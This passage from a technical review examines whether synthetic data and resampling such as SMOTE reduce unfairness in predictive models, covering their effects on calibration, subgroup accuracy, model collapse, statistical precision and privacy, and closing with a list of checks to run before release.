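- CART, which builds records column by column with decision trees
- SMOTE-NC, a version of SMOTE that accepts categories as well as numbers

They trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, on the combined real and synthetic records, leaving out the sex column, and tested it on held-out real records. Without augmentation, the parity gap between men and women on Adult was 0.178. The table shows the gap for each of four ways of adding records.

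| Records added until | Copula | CTGAN | TVAE | CART | SMOTE-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women have the men's ratio of outcomes | 0.151 | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.124 |
| Both groups are the same size | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.162 |
| Both outcomes are equally common in each group | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.181 |
| All four cells are equal (full balancing) | 0.161 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.188 |

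Full balancing widened the gap with four of the five generators, although it gave men and women identical outcome rates in the training table. Matching the men's ratio narrowed the gap with all five. Panagiotou and colleagues note that matching the ratio usually takes fewer synthetic records, so it adds fewer unrealistic ones. Full balancing also makes positive predictions more common for both men and women, which can widen the difference between their rates.

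The methods rank differently on the equal opportunity gap, which was 0.059 without augmentation. Full balancing with CART reduced it to 0.048, while matching the ratio with CART, the best choice for parity, raised it to 0.109. On German Credit, the differences are hard to interpret because the dataset has only 1,000 people.

Panagiotou and colleagues also report that balancing the outcomes can improve AUC. But their AUC for the real Adult data is 0.798, while similar models in other studies reach about 0.93. They probably calculated it from yes-or-no predictions, which would make it equal to balanced accuracy. Full balancing with CART raised this figure to 0.814 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.868 to 0.836, and a lower cut-off could have had the same effect. The study compared the generators with unaugmented data and TabFairGAN, but not with reweighting or threshold adjustment, so it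 helps an analyst choose a generator but not decide whether to use one.

### Threshold changes and other later remedies

The workshop paper *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* reports that separate thresholds for demographic groups gave 1.5–4% higher balanced accuracy than models trained on data augmented with SMOTE or a GAN. The separate thresholds also improved balanced accuracy for the worst-off group.

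Privacy requirements can change which method works better. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* found that private synthetic data worked well as a preprocessing step for imbalanced data. Weighting the outcome classes was an alternative for tables with many columns, where private generators struggle.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight ways to correct unfairness at different stages of learning from private synthetic data. Three change the data before training: reweighting, Feldman and colleagues' feature repair, and learned fair representations, which re-encode each record to hide the person's group. Two constrain training, and three adjust the finished model's predictions. The experiments covered Adult, COMPAS, Utah income data and a simulated dataset, with 12 privacy levels, three types of model and 20 random seeds. They tested every model on held-out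 records from the original datasets, not on synthetic records.

Across about 21,000 pairs of runs with and without a remedy, the remedies narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 0.12 on average and the parity gap by 0.09. The difference in accuracy between groups widened by 0.02. To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured how far each result was from perfect performance with no gap:

distance = √[½(1 − performance)² + ½ gap²]

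Adjusting predictions came closer than changing the table in 73% of comparisons, and closer than constraining the training in 79%. The average advantages were modest, at 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. Each comparison used the method from each stage that did best in that run, which a user could not know in advance.

The adjustments had an advantage over the other remedies because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned them on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. When the researchers repeated the tests with private tuning data, the conclusions held. The researchers suggest that adjustments work well because they act on the model's predictions, while the other remedies must learn a correction from noisy data. Reweighting was the most stable of the three changes to the table, but it reduced performance and did little to improve equal opportunity.

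Every private model in this benchmark was trained on synthetic records, whichever remedy was used, so the benchmark does not test augmentation against reweighting. The results suggest that, once the data are synthetic, correcting a model's decisions usually works better than correcting the data again.

### Cuts inside the generator against later remedies

The eight remedies all act after the generator has finished. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob and colleagues extended the same benchmark to include their three sets of cuts, which act inside the generator. They used the MST generator, XGBoost and five seeds. The table shows parity gaps on real people at two privacy budgets, where 1 is the stricter.

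| Remedy | Adult, budget 1 | Adult, budget 10 | COMPAS, budget 1 | COMPAS, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Reweighting | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| Feature repair | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.205 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| Exponentiated gradient (training) | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.053 |
| Grid search (training) | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
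| Reject option | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Equalised odds adjustment | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.485 | 0.415 |
| Cut for unawareness | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Cut for conditional fairness | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| Cut for demographic parity | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.148 |

At budget 10, the cut for demographic parity had the smallest gap on Adult, 0.006 against 0.015 for the equalised odds adjustment. On COMPAS the adjustment had a much smaller gap than the cut, 0.023 against 0.148. Golob and colleagues suggest that later remedies can do better where the private generator has captured few links between group and outcome, which leaves little to cut. Reweighting halved the gap on COMPAS at budget 10 but widened it in the other three columns.

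Almost every method in this comparison was about as accurate as predicting the more common outcome for everyone, so none of these figures identifies a good model. The equalised odds adjustment is an example. Under equalised odds, the parity gap is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Base rates in Adult differ by about 0.195, so a gap of 0.015 would mean that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by only about eight percentage points. The gap would then be small largely because the model barely separates high earners from low earners. MST may partly explain the poor accuracy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that models trained on its data performed well below those trained on real data, even with weak privacy, and they based their main results on a better generator, AIM.

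### When real records are scarce

Theory predicts that augmentation does more damage when an organisation has very few real records, which is when it should matter most. In the lender's balanced cell, 200 of the 300 women are synthetic, or 67%, and the generator's error is around 0.10 by the 1/√n rule. With only 25 real approved women, 92% of the cell would be synthetic and the error would be around 0.20. Multiplying the synthetic share by the error gives a rough measure of the damage, which rises from 0.07 to 0.18.

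Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, where they trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest CT slices (single cross-sectional images). They adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce slices for a given sex, age group and diagnosis, and generated 2,000 for each of the 20 combinations. For each of ten sex and age subgroups, they scored the models using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

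| Training data | Average of subgroups | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced selection of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Adding synthetic slices nearly doubled the worst subgroup's score when there were plenty of real ones. With only 500 real slices, the model trained on both kinds did worse than one trained on all the real data. Synthetic slices then outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1, so there was little real data to offset the generator's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as harm from the synthetic data, but they did not train a model on the 500 real slices alone. Adding synthetic slices may have been better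 than using those 500 alone, even though the model did worse than one with over 100 times as much real data.

Training on synthetic data first and real data second worked much better than mixing them. The model learned general features from the synthetic slices, then trained on 585 real ones at a tenth of the learning rate. This raised the worst subgroup's score from 0.16 to 0.52 with almost the same data, so an organisation with few real records should not simply mix them with synthetic ones.

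The improvements over real data alone are less certain, because information about the test patients could have reached the models through the synthetic slices. The generator was trained on 62,829 other real slices, and the study's description of its partitions implies that most or all of the test slices came from that set. The comparison between mixing and sequencing is safer, because both used the same synthetic slices. The balance between age groups is also doubtful, since a separate model identified the requested age group in only about a third of the synthetic slices, compared with a fifth expected by chance.

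### Comparing the price of real and synthetic records

More real records are the hardest alternative to beat. *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) tested adding from 400 to 3,600 synthetic records. The model's loss fell steadily as records were added and was clearly lower than without augmentation, but a model trained on all the original real records did better.

To compare costs, an organisation needs to know how many real records would help as much as the synthetic ones. Suppose 200 synthetic records of approved women improve the lender's model as much as 20 more real ones would, and each real file costs $50 to recover. The synthetic records are then worth $1,000, and if the generator costs more than that to build and check, recovering the real files is cheaper. The calculation changes if real records can't be obtained, for example because a disease is rare.

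Ibrahim and colleagues say their sequence makes real data 100 times as efficient, because a model trained this way with 585 real slices did better than one trained on 58,499. But the 585 excludes the real slices used to train the generator. Including those, the sequence used 63,414 real slices, more than the model it beat. A hospital with 585 slices could still benefit if someone else had already built and shared the generator, but it could not build one from those slices alone.

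Organisations also need real records for testing, and Ibrahim and colleagues propose using synthetic test data where these are scarce. For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, synthetic slices estimated the score with an average error of 0.08, against 0.18 for the small real test. For larger subgroups, real slices were more accurate, with an average error of 0.07 against 0.18 for synthetic ones. They measured these errors against a larger set of real slices from a pool, and the generator had trained on 72% of that pool, so the synthetic estimates may be less reliable for patients the generator has never seen.

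### Reasons to repair the data anyway

Separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's sex and use it in the decision, which may be illegal or impossible. A lender that is allowed to use sex only during development can reweight or augment its training data, train a model without the sex column and apply one cut-off to everyone. This argument supports reweighting as much as adding synthetic records.

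Synthetic records have a stronger advantage when the data will be published as a table. Users can ignore a column of weights and, as Golob and colleagues point out, can drop, alter or replace any remedy applied later, but a correction in the records themselves reaches every user. The publisher could replace the weights with extra copies of real records, but this would expose the people they describe. If privacy already requires a synthetic table, the publisher needs a generator anyway, and the main added drawback of correcting for fairness is lost accuracy.

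## Errors and new biases that the repairs introduce

Tests on held-out records of real people reveal lost accuracy, but a repaired table can have other problems that accuracy does not measure. It can include records of people who could not exist, distort risks, represent small groups poorly or expose the people whose records it imitates. If an organisation publishes the table, these problems reach everyone who uses it.

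### Impossible and uninformative records

SMOTE places each new record on the line between two real ones, but in many columns the values between the recorded ones are meaningless. If a lender codes renters as 0 and homeowners as 1, a record midway between them gets 0.5, which matches neither category. SMOTE suits continuous variables, so users with categorical data must round the results or choose a version for mixed data (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*).

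Rounding doesn't preserve relationships between columns. Suppose one approved woman earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, another earns $80,000 and owes $8,000, and the table also stores debt divided by income (0.5 and 0.1). A synthetic record midway between them has an income of $60,000, debts of $14,000 and a stored ratio of 0.3, but the correct ratio is about 0.23. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn of similar errors in clinical tables, where laboratory values constrain one another. A publisher can avoid the ratio error by generating only the basic columns and calculating the rest from them.

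A synthetic record can also look plausible but have the wrong label. Intharah and colleagues describe a test for this. An analyst hides part of the larger class, runs SMOTE on the remaining data, and counts the synthetic records whose nearest original neighbour is a hidden one. The researchers who devised the test found that synthetic records were frequently closer to the hidden class than to their own, but all of this evidence comes from one research group. Some overlap is normal, because real approved women can also resemble refused ones. The lender should run the same count on real approved women it has held back, and worry only if the synthetic ones do clearly worse.

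Ordinary test scores can miss errors in synthetic records. For example, synthetic approvals among refused applicants make a model approve more people, which raises its true positive rate even though the records are wrong. Of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, only six examined the resampled records directly.

Interpolation also limits what a new record can add. If the two parent records are unrelated and each has variance σ², the variance of the new record is

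E[(1 − λ)² + λ²] σ² = (1/3 + 1/3) σ² = ⅔ σ²

SMOTE creates each synthetic record by interpolating between two real ones. If those two are drawn independently, the synthetic records have the right average but a third less variance. If they are close neighbours, less variance is lost, but the new record is nearly a copy of them. Intharah and colleagues report theoretical support for both problems. With a fixed number of neighbours, SMOTE tends towards copying real records as their number grows, and in tables with very many columns it preserves averages but reduces variability.

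### Distorted risk estimates

Balancing changes how common each outcome is in the training data, so the model's scores no longer match real frequencies. If n₀ people have the common outcome and n₁ have the rare one, perfect balancing multiplies the odds of the rare outcome by n₀/n₁, which adds log(n₀/n₁) to the log-odds.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this shift in models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. The training set had 2,177 benign and 518 malignant cases, so the formula predicts a shift of log(2,177/518) = 1.44, enough to turn a true risk of 20% into 51%. They calculated the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's log-odds so that its average predicted risk matches the observed one. It was close to 0 without balancing, −1.32 after SMOTE and −1.50 after random removal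 of benign cases. The last two are close to the −1.44 that would cancel the predicted shift.

Balancing did not improve the ranking of patients, since AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. At a cut-off of 0.5, the original model found only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Balancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.192. The inflated scores would also lead to unnecessary treatment. To measure this, van den Goorbergh and colleagues used net benefit, which weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones:

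net benefit = TP/N − [t/(1 − t)] × FP/N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients, and t is the risk above which a doctor would treat. When t was 0.3 or higher, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than using them.

Later studies also found that balancing distorts predicted risks, but by different amounts. Andersen and colleagues compared original and balanced training data for ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing did not generally improve AUC, and SMOTE lowered it by about 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. For predictions of survival after sepsis, SMOTE raised the score from 0.067 to 0.225 while AUC stayed at 0.70. Intharah and colleagues tested a newer model, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 tasks.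 SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a smaller loss of calibration. Across five datasets and two types of tree model, SMOTE increased the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.061. Recalibrating the scores on held-out real records reduced it to 0.021. These figures are weaker evidence than the clinical ones because four of the five datasets were only mildly imbalanced and the reported sample sizes for the Adult dataset are inconsistent.

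Liu also found that subtracting the expected shift does not repair a model trained with SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the features of the rare cases as well as their number. Andersen and colleagues' results for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, show the same problem. The formula predicts a shift of log(96/4) = 3.18. Copying cases moved the calibration intercept of an XGBoost model from −0.20 to −3.27, but SMOTE moved it only to −1.81. Subtracting 3.18 after SMOTE would therefore have turned an overestimate of risk into an underestimate.

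Recalibration on real outcomes is safer. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, a logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibration lowered the SMOTE model's score to 0.123, no better than leaving SMOTE out. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the damage.

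Fairness repairs can shift one group's scores and not another's. If the lender's model uses sex, for example, full balancing raises women's scores but not men's. Recalibrating everyone together then leaves women's scores too high and men's too low relative to the recorded labels. Recalibrating each group separately brings women's average score back to 25%, which undoes the repair. A lender that needs both accurate risk estimates and more approvals for women should keep the original scores and change the cut-off, unless it has evidence that the labels are wrong.

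Oversampling can distort predicted risks without widening the gaps between groups. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared models with and without oversampling. Nine of the 14 studies that measured calibration found it worse after oversampling. Of the five that measured differences between groups, four found smaller disparities and one had mixed results. These counts are approximate because AI systems screened the studies from titles and abstracts.

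### Synthetic data that serve some groups better than others

A generator can reproduce one group well and another badly, even if both have the right approval rate. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, assume that the real data are sound and call a generator fair if synthetic data are about as useful as real data for every group. For groups k and s, this requires

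|[u(synthetic, k) − u(real, k)] − [u(synthetic, s) − u(real, s)]| ≤ τ

Here u is a measure of usefulness on real test records from the group, such as the AUC of a model trained on the data, and τ is the tolerance. Suppose synthetic training data lower AUC from 0.85 to 0.84 for men and from 0.80 to 0.74 for women. The losses are 0.01 and 0.06, a difference of 0.05, so the generator fails at any tolerance below 0.05. The original difference in AUC between men and women does not count against the generator.

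Unequal losses have several causes. A generator may be too simple for one group's data. If approval depends on income alone for men but on a combination of income and career length for women, a generator that reproduces only the relationships between pairs of columns will describe men better. Small samples cause errors even when the generator is flexible enough. An estimated share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points among 100 approved women and about three among 300 approved men. Noise added for privacy also affects smaller groups more, since an error of five records changes a count of 100 by 5% but a count of 300 by less than 2%.

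Andrey and colleagues separated these causes with simulated tables of 40,000 records and six yes-or-no columns, one of which marked the group. They changed the size of one group, the complexity of its data, or both:

- When the group made up 10% of the records instead of half, every generator they tested without strong privacy described it less accurately than the majority.
- When its data had more complex relationships, generators too simple to represent them nearly always favoured the other group.
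- When the group was both small and complex, the errors added up. Even AIM, a generator flexible enough for both groups, sometimes chose a structure that suited only the majority.
- Strong privacy noise made AIM less accurate for the complex group even when the groups were equally large. It had no visible effect on the simpler MST generator, whose other errors were much larger.

The next experiment used nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten times as many white as Black people. All the generators reproduced Black people's data less accurately than white people's. For the generator AIM without privacy noise, the average total variation distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns was 0.032 for white men and 0.120 for Black men.

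### One generator per group

Fitting a separate generator to each group prevents the majority from determining the structure for everyone, but each generator then learns from fewer records. In the census data, separate AIM generators reduced the distance from 0.120 to 0.030 for Black men and from 0.032 to 0.016 for white men. Andrey and colleagues write that separate generators did worse under strong privacy, but in their figures for pairs of columns, separate generators did worse in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

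More accurate records did not always lead to better predictions. The table shows how much AUC fell, in hundredths, when an income-prediction model was trained on synthetic instead of real data. The first number in each cell is for one shared generator, and the second is for separate generators. GreedyBayes adds no privacy noise and here lets each data column depend on up to three others. A smaller privacy budget means stronger privacy.

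| Generator | Everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, budget 10 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 1.05 / 0.77 | 1.37 / 1.21 | 1.27 / 0.75 |
| AIM, budget 1 | 1.34 / 1.47 | 1.20 / 1.36 | 1.56 / 1.56 | 2.04 / 2.55 | 1.91 / 2.71 |
| GreedyBayes | 4.86 / 3.04 | 5.42 / 2.74 | 3.89 / 3.35 | 6.14 / 8.26 | 4.55 / 4.01 |
| MST, budget 1 | 9.39 / 9.05 | 7.93 / 7.33 | 10.35 / 12.79 | 8.03 / 16.67 | 9.95 / 11.92 |

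With AIM, separate generators helped every group at the looser privacy budget but hurt both Black groups most when privacy was strict. With MST, they doubled the loss for Black men. Privacy noise cannot explain this, because the loss was almost as large without noise (16.17). Poor fidelity cannot explain it either, because without noise the separate MST generators more than halved the distance for Black men. Andrey and colleagues suggest that separate models can miss information that matters for the prediction.

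A compromise is partial pooling, which Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe as combining each group's own data with a pattern common to all groups. For a single average, it can take the form

estimate = w × group's average + (1 − w) × overall average

where the weight w grows with the number of records in the group. Small groups borrow more, so their estimates are more stable, but they also look more like the majority.

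### Wrong group sizes in synthetic medical records

Generators can also get the sizes of groups wrong. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three GANs on MIMIC-III intensive care records and compared each subgroup's share of the synthetic patients with its share of the real ones. They defined subgroups by race, age, sex and whether the patient died. A subgroup counted as highly under-represented if its synthetic share was below 80% of its real share.

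The errors did not always follow the expected pattern. CTGAN produced too few surviving white patients, especially older women, and too many Black men who died. A model trained on such data could overestimate Black men's risk of death.

To reduce these errors, Salarian and colleagues added synthetic patients to every combination of race, age and sex that had fewer than 150 real patients. They kept only the synthetic batches that a classifier could not easily tell from real patients, then retrained the GAN on the enlarged table.

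| Generator | Highly under-represented subgroups, before and after | Accurately represented subgroups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 / 12 | 31 / 44 |
| HealthGAN | 24 / 13 | 25 / 47 (or 38, elsewhere in the paper) |
| CTGAN | 21 / 16 | 22 / 31 |

The shares clearly improved, but the test did not measure whether the records were realistic or useful for prediction. Small subgroups can also miss their targets by chance. A generator that produces 25 members of a subgroup on average will produce fewer than 20 about 13% of the time.

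### Subgroups hidden by a balanced table

A table balanced by sex can still be very unequal among women. Suppose that 320 of the 400 women in the lender's table are white and 80 are Black, and that the lender approved 90 of the white women and 10 of the Black women. Full balancing adds 200 approved women to the table.

| | Original approval rate | 200 added in the original proportions | 200 added, all white |
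|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 28% | 54% | 56% |
| Black women | 12.5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| All women | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Either way, women reach the men's rate of 50%, but the gap between white and Black women widens from about 16 percentage points to 24 if the generator preserves the proportions, and to 43 if it produces only white women. The second outcome is extreme but possible because, as Bi and colleagues explain, GANs can drop rare types of people while overall quality measures remain good. If the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans, higher scores for white women can also push some Black women out of the approved group.

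In Andrey and colleagues' census results, an average hid a worse result for a subgroup, although this came from fitting separate generators, not from balancing by sex. With GreedyBayes, separate generators cut white men's loss from 5.42 to 2.74 but raised Black men's from 6.14 to 8.26. With ten white men for every Black man, the average loss for men still fell from about 5.5 to 3.2. A check by sex alone would have shown an improvement for both men and women.

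The obvious remedy is to balance combinations of attributes, but this quickly leaves very few records in each combination. The two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands that Salarian and colleagues use give 40 combinations, or 80 with the outcome. The lender would have to model approved Black women from ten real files. Partial pooling could help, because the records of white women and Black men also carry information about how income, debts and careers are related. If the estimates are still too uncertain, the lender needs more real records.

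### Training on earlier models' output

Errors can accumulate when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. In an earlier example, the model rejected all 20 women with one profile, although the lender had approved 8 of them. If the lender adds the model's decisions to its records as labels, a single round takes the approval rate for this profile from 40% in the original records to zero in the new ones.

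Generators can lose groups by chance. If three of 1,000 real people have a rare combination of features, a perfect generator that draws 1,000 new people has about a 5% chance of producing none with that combination. A later generator trained only on those synthetic records cannot bring the combination back. Systematic errors grow faster. If each generator is trained on the previous one's output and reproduces only 90% of a group's share, the group falls to 59% of its original share after five rounds.

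*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes the general problem as model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose diversity and misrepresent unusual cases. Andrey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several cycles of generation produced unfairness from initially unbiased data.

Fairness may deteriorate before the usual signs of model collapse appear. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, using a dataset of short biographies. Demographic disparities grew even as the models became better at predicting text, and the increase was largest when models trained on their own output. These results are for text, so the effect may be larger or smaller in tabular data.

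Drawing a fixed number of records from each cell in every round stops the cells' shares from drifting, but it doesn't preserve variety within a cell. If SMOTE interpolated between unrelated records and replaced the whole cell each time, the variance after three rounds would be (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the original. An organisation should therefore keep the original records, label synthetic records and decisions made by models, and fit each new generator to real data.

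### Intervals that are too narrow

Treating invented values as observations makes estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose the lender wants to know what share of approved women have long careers. With 100 real files and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If it adds 200 synthetic women and applies the usual formula to all 300, the standard error appears to be 2.9 points. But the generator learned from the same 100 files, so its records repeat their sampling error and add some of their own:

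true variance = σ²/100 + (2/3)² × σ²/200

With σ = 0.5, this gives a standard error of 5.5 points, which is larger than the error from the real files alone. A supposed 95% confidence interval would contain the true share only 69% of the time, or about 32% of the time with 2,000 synthetic women.

Imputation has the same effect, and the effect is larger in groups with more missing values. If values are missing at random and an analyst replaces them with the group's average, the apparent standard error of that average is too small by the share of values that are missing. In the lender's income data, it is 25% too small for women and 10% too small for men. A test for differences between the groups would then be overconfident, mainly because of the women's data.

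Multiple imputation can correct this by combining two sources of uncertainty from its m completed tables:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) B

W is the average of the ordinary variances, and B is the variance of the estimates between tables. If five tables give W = 4 and B = 1.5, the total variance is 4 + (1 + 1/5) × 1.5 = 5.8, so the standard error is 2.4 instead of 2.0. The method works only if the tables also reflect uncertainty about the imputation model. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe how to do this by drawing new model parameters for each table. Synthetic tables need different formulas for combining the estimates, but the principle is the same.

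Other methods use real records to correct the invented ones. Prediction-powered inference compares predictions with true values where both are available. If the predictions overestimate known incomes by $1,000 on average, the analyst subtracts $1,000 from the average predicted income and includes the correction's uncertainty in the confidence interval. According to Abdel-Azim and colleagues, this method can remain valid even with a poor prediction model, but it requires values to be missing completely at random. SynSurr uses predictions only to support a regression on the real outcomes, and it requires the weaker assumption that those outcomes are missing at random. For fully synthetic data, Bi and colleagues report corrections that bring intervals close to their stated reliability.

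Testing on contaminated records can also create false certainty. If the lender runs SMOTE before setting test records aside, some synthetic training records are interpolated from test records. Intharah and colleagues examined 110 applications of SMOTE in full and found that 46 resampled the data before splitting them. They also found eight studies that measured the effect, all of which reported inflated results.

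### Privacy risks for small groups

SMOTE compromises the privacy of the people it is meant to help, because it creates synthetic records by interpolating only between real records in the minority class. The synthetic records lie on straight lines between real ones, and *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) demonstrates two attacks that exploit this.

In a table that mixes real and synthetic records, an attacker looks for three records on one line. If no three real records line up, the middle one must be synthetic, and this identifies every real record. In a table that contains only synthetic records, the attacker uses a second attack, reconstructing the lines and finding the points where at least three meet, which are the original records. According to Intharah and colleagues, every record recovered by this second attack was real, and the attack found 85% of the real records on average. That share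 approached 100% when the common class was at least 20 times as large as the rare one.

If the lender published its balanced table, it would put the privacy of its 100 approved women at risk, but not that of its approved men. A common privacy check, which measures how close synthetic records are to real ones, failed to detect this kind of leak.

Neural generators create a similar inequality when they memorise records. Bi and colleagues report that generators overfit disproportionately in under-represented groups, and that membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a person was in the training data, work best where generators overfit. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, but the noise it adds reduces data quality most for small groups. A lender that only wants to train its own model can avoid this trade-off by keeping the augmented table private.

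### Checks before release

A publisher should set aside real records before any repair and use them for the following checks.

| Possible harm | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible records | List rules that real records always satisfy, such as a ratio matching its parts, and test every synthetic record | Any violation |
| Wrong labels | Hide some refusals and find the nearest neighbours of synthetic approvals | More lie next to hidden refusals than real approvals do |
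| Distorted risks | Compare predicted and observed rates in each group | A calibration intercept far from 0 |
| Poor quality for a group | Train on real and on synthetic data, and compare the loss of AUC by group | One group loses much more |
| Hidden subgroups | Repeat the previous check for combinations such as race and sex | A subgroup loses while its larger group gains |
| Feedback | Compare each new table with the same original sample | Shares or gaps keep moving in one direction |
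| False precision | Repeat the whole procedure, including the generator, on resampled real data | Estimates vary more than their stated standard errors |
| Privacy leaks | Run attacks designed for the generator and count successes by group | Attacks succeed more often for one group |

Bi and colleagues also recommend measuring precision and recall within each subgroup. Precision is the share of synthetic records that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real records that the synthetic ones cover. A generator whose records for Black women are realistic but nearly identical has high precision and low recall for that subgroup.

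These checks need enough real people in each subgroup. If the true positive rate is about 60%, detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two subgroups takes roughly 190 people with the positive label in each, even by the loose standard of two standard errors. With ten approved Black women, the standard error of their rate alone is 15 points. The lender can combine several years of records or collect new ones. If it can do neither, it should state in the published table's documentation that it could not test the data for Black women.
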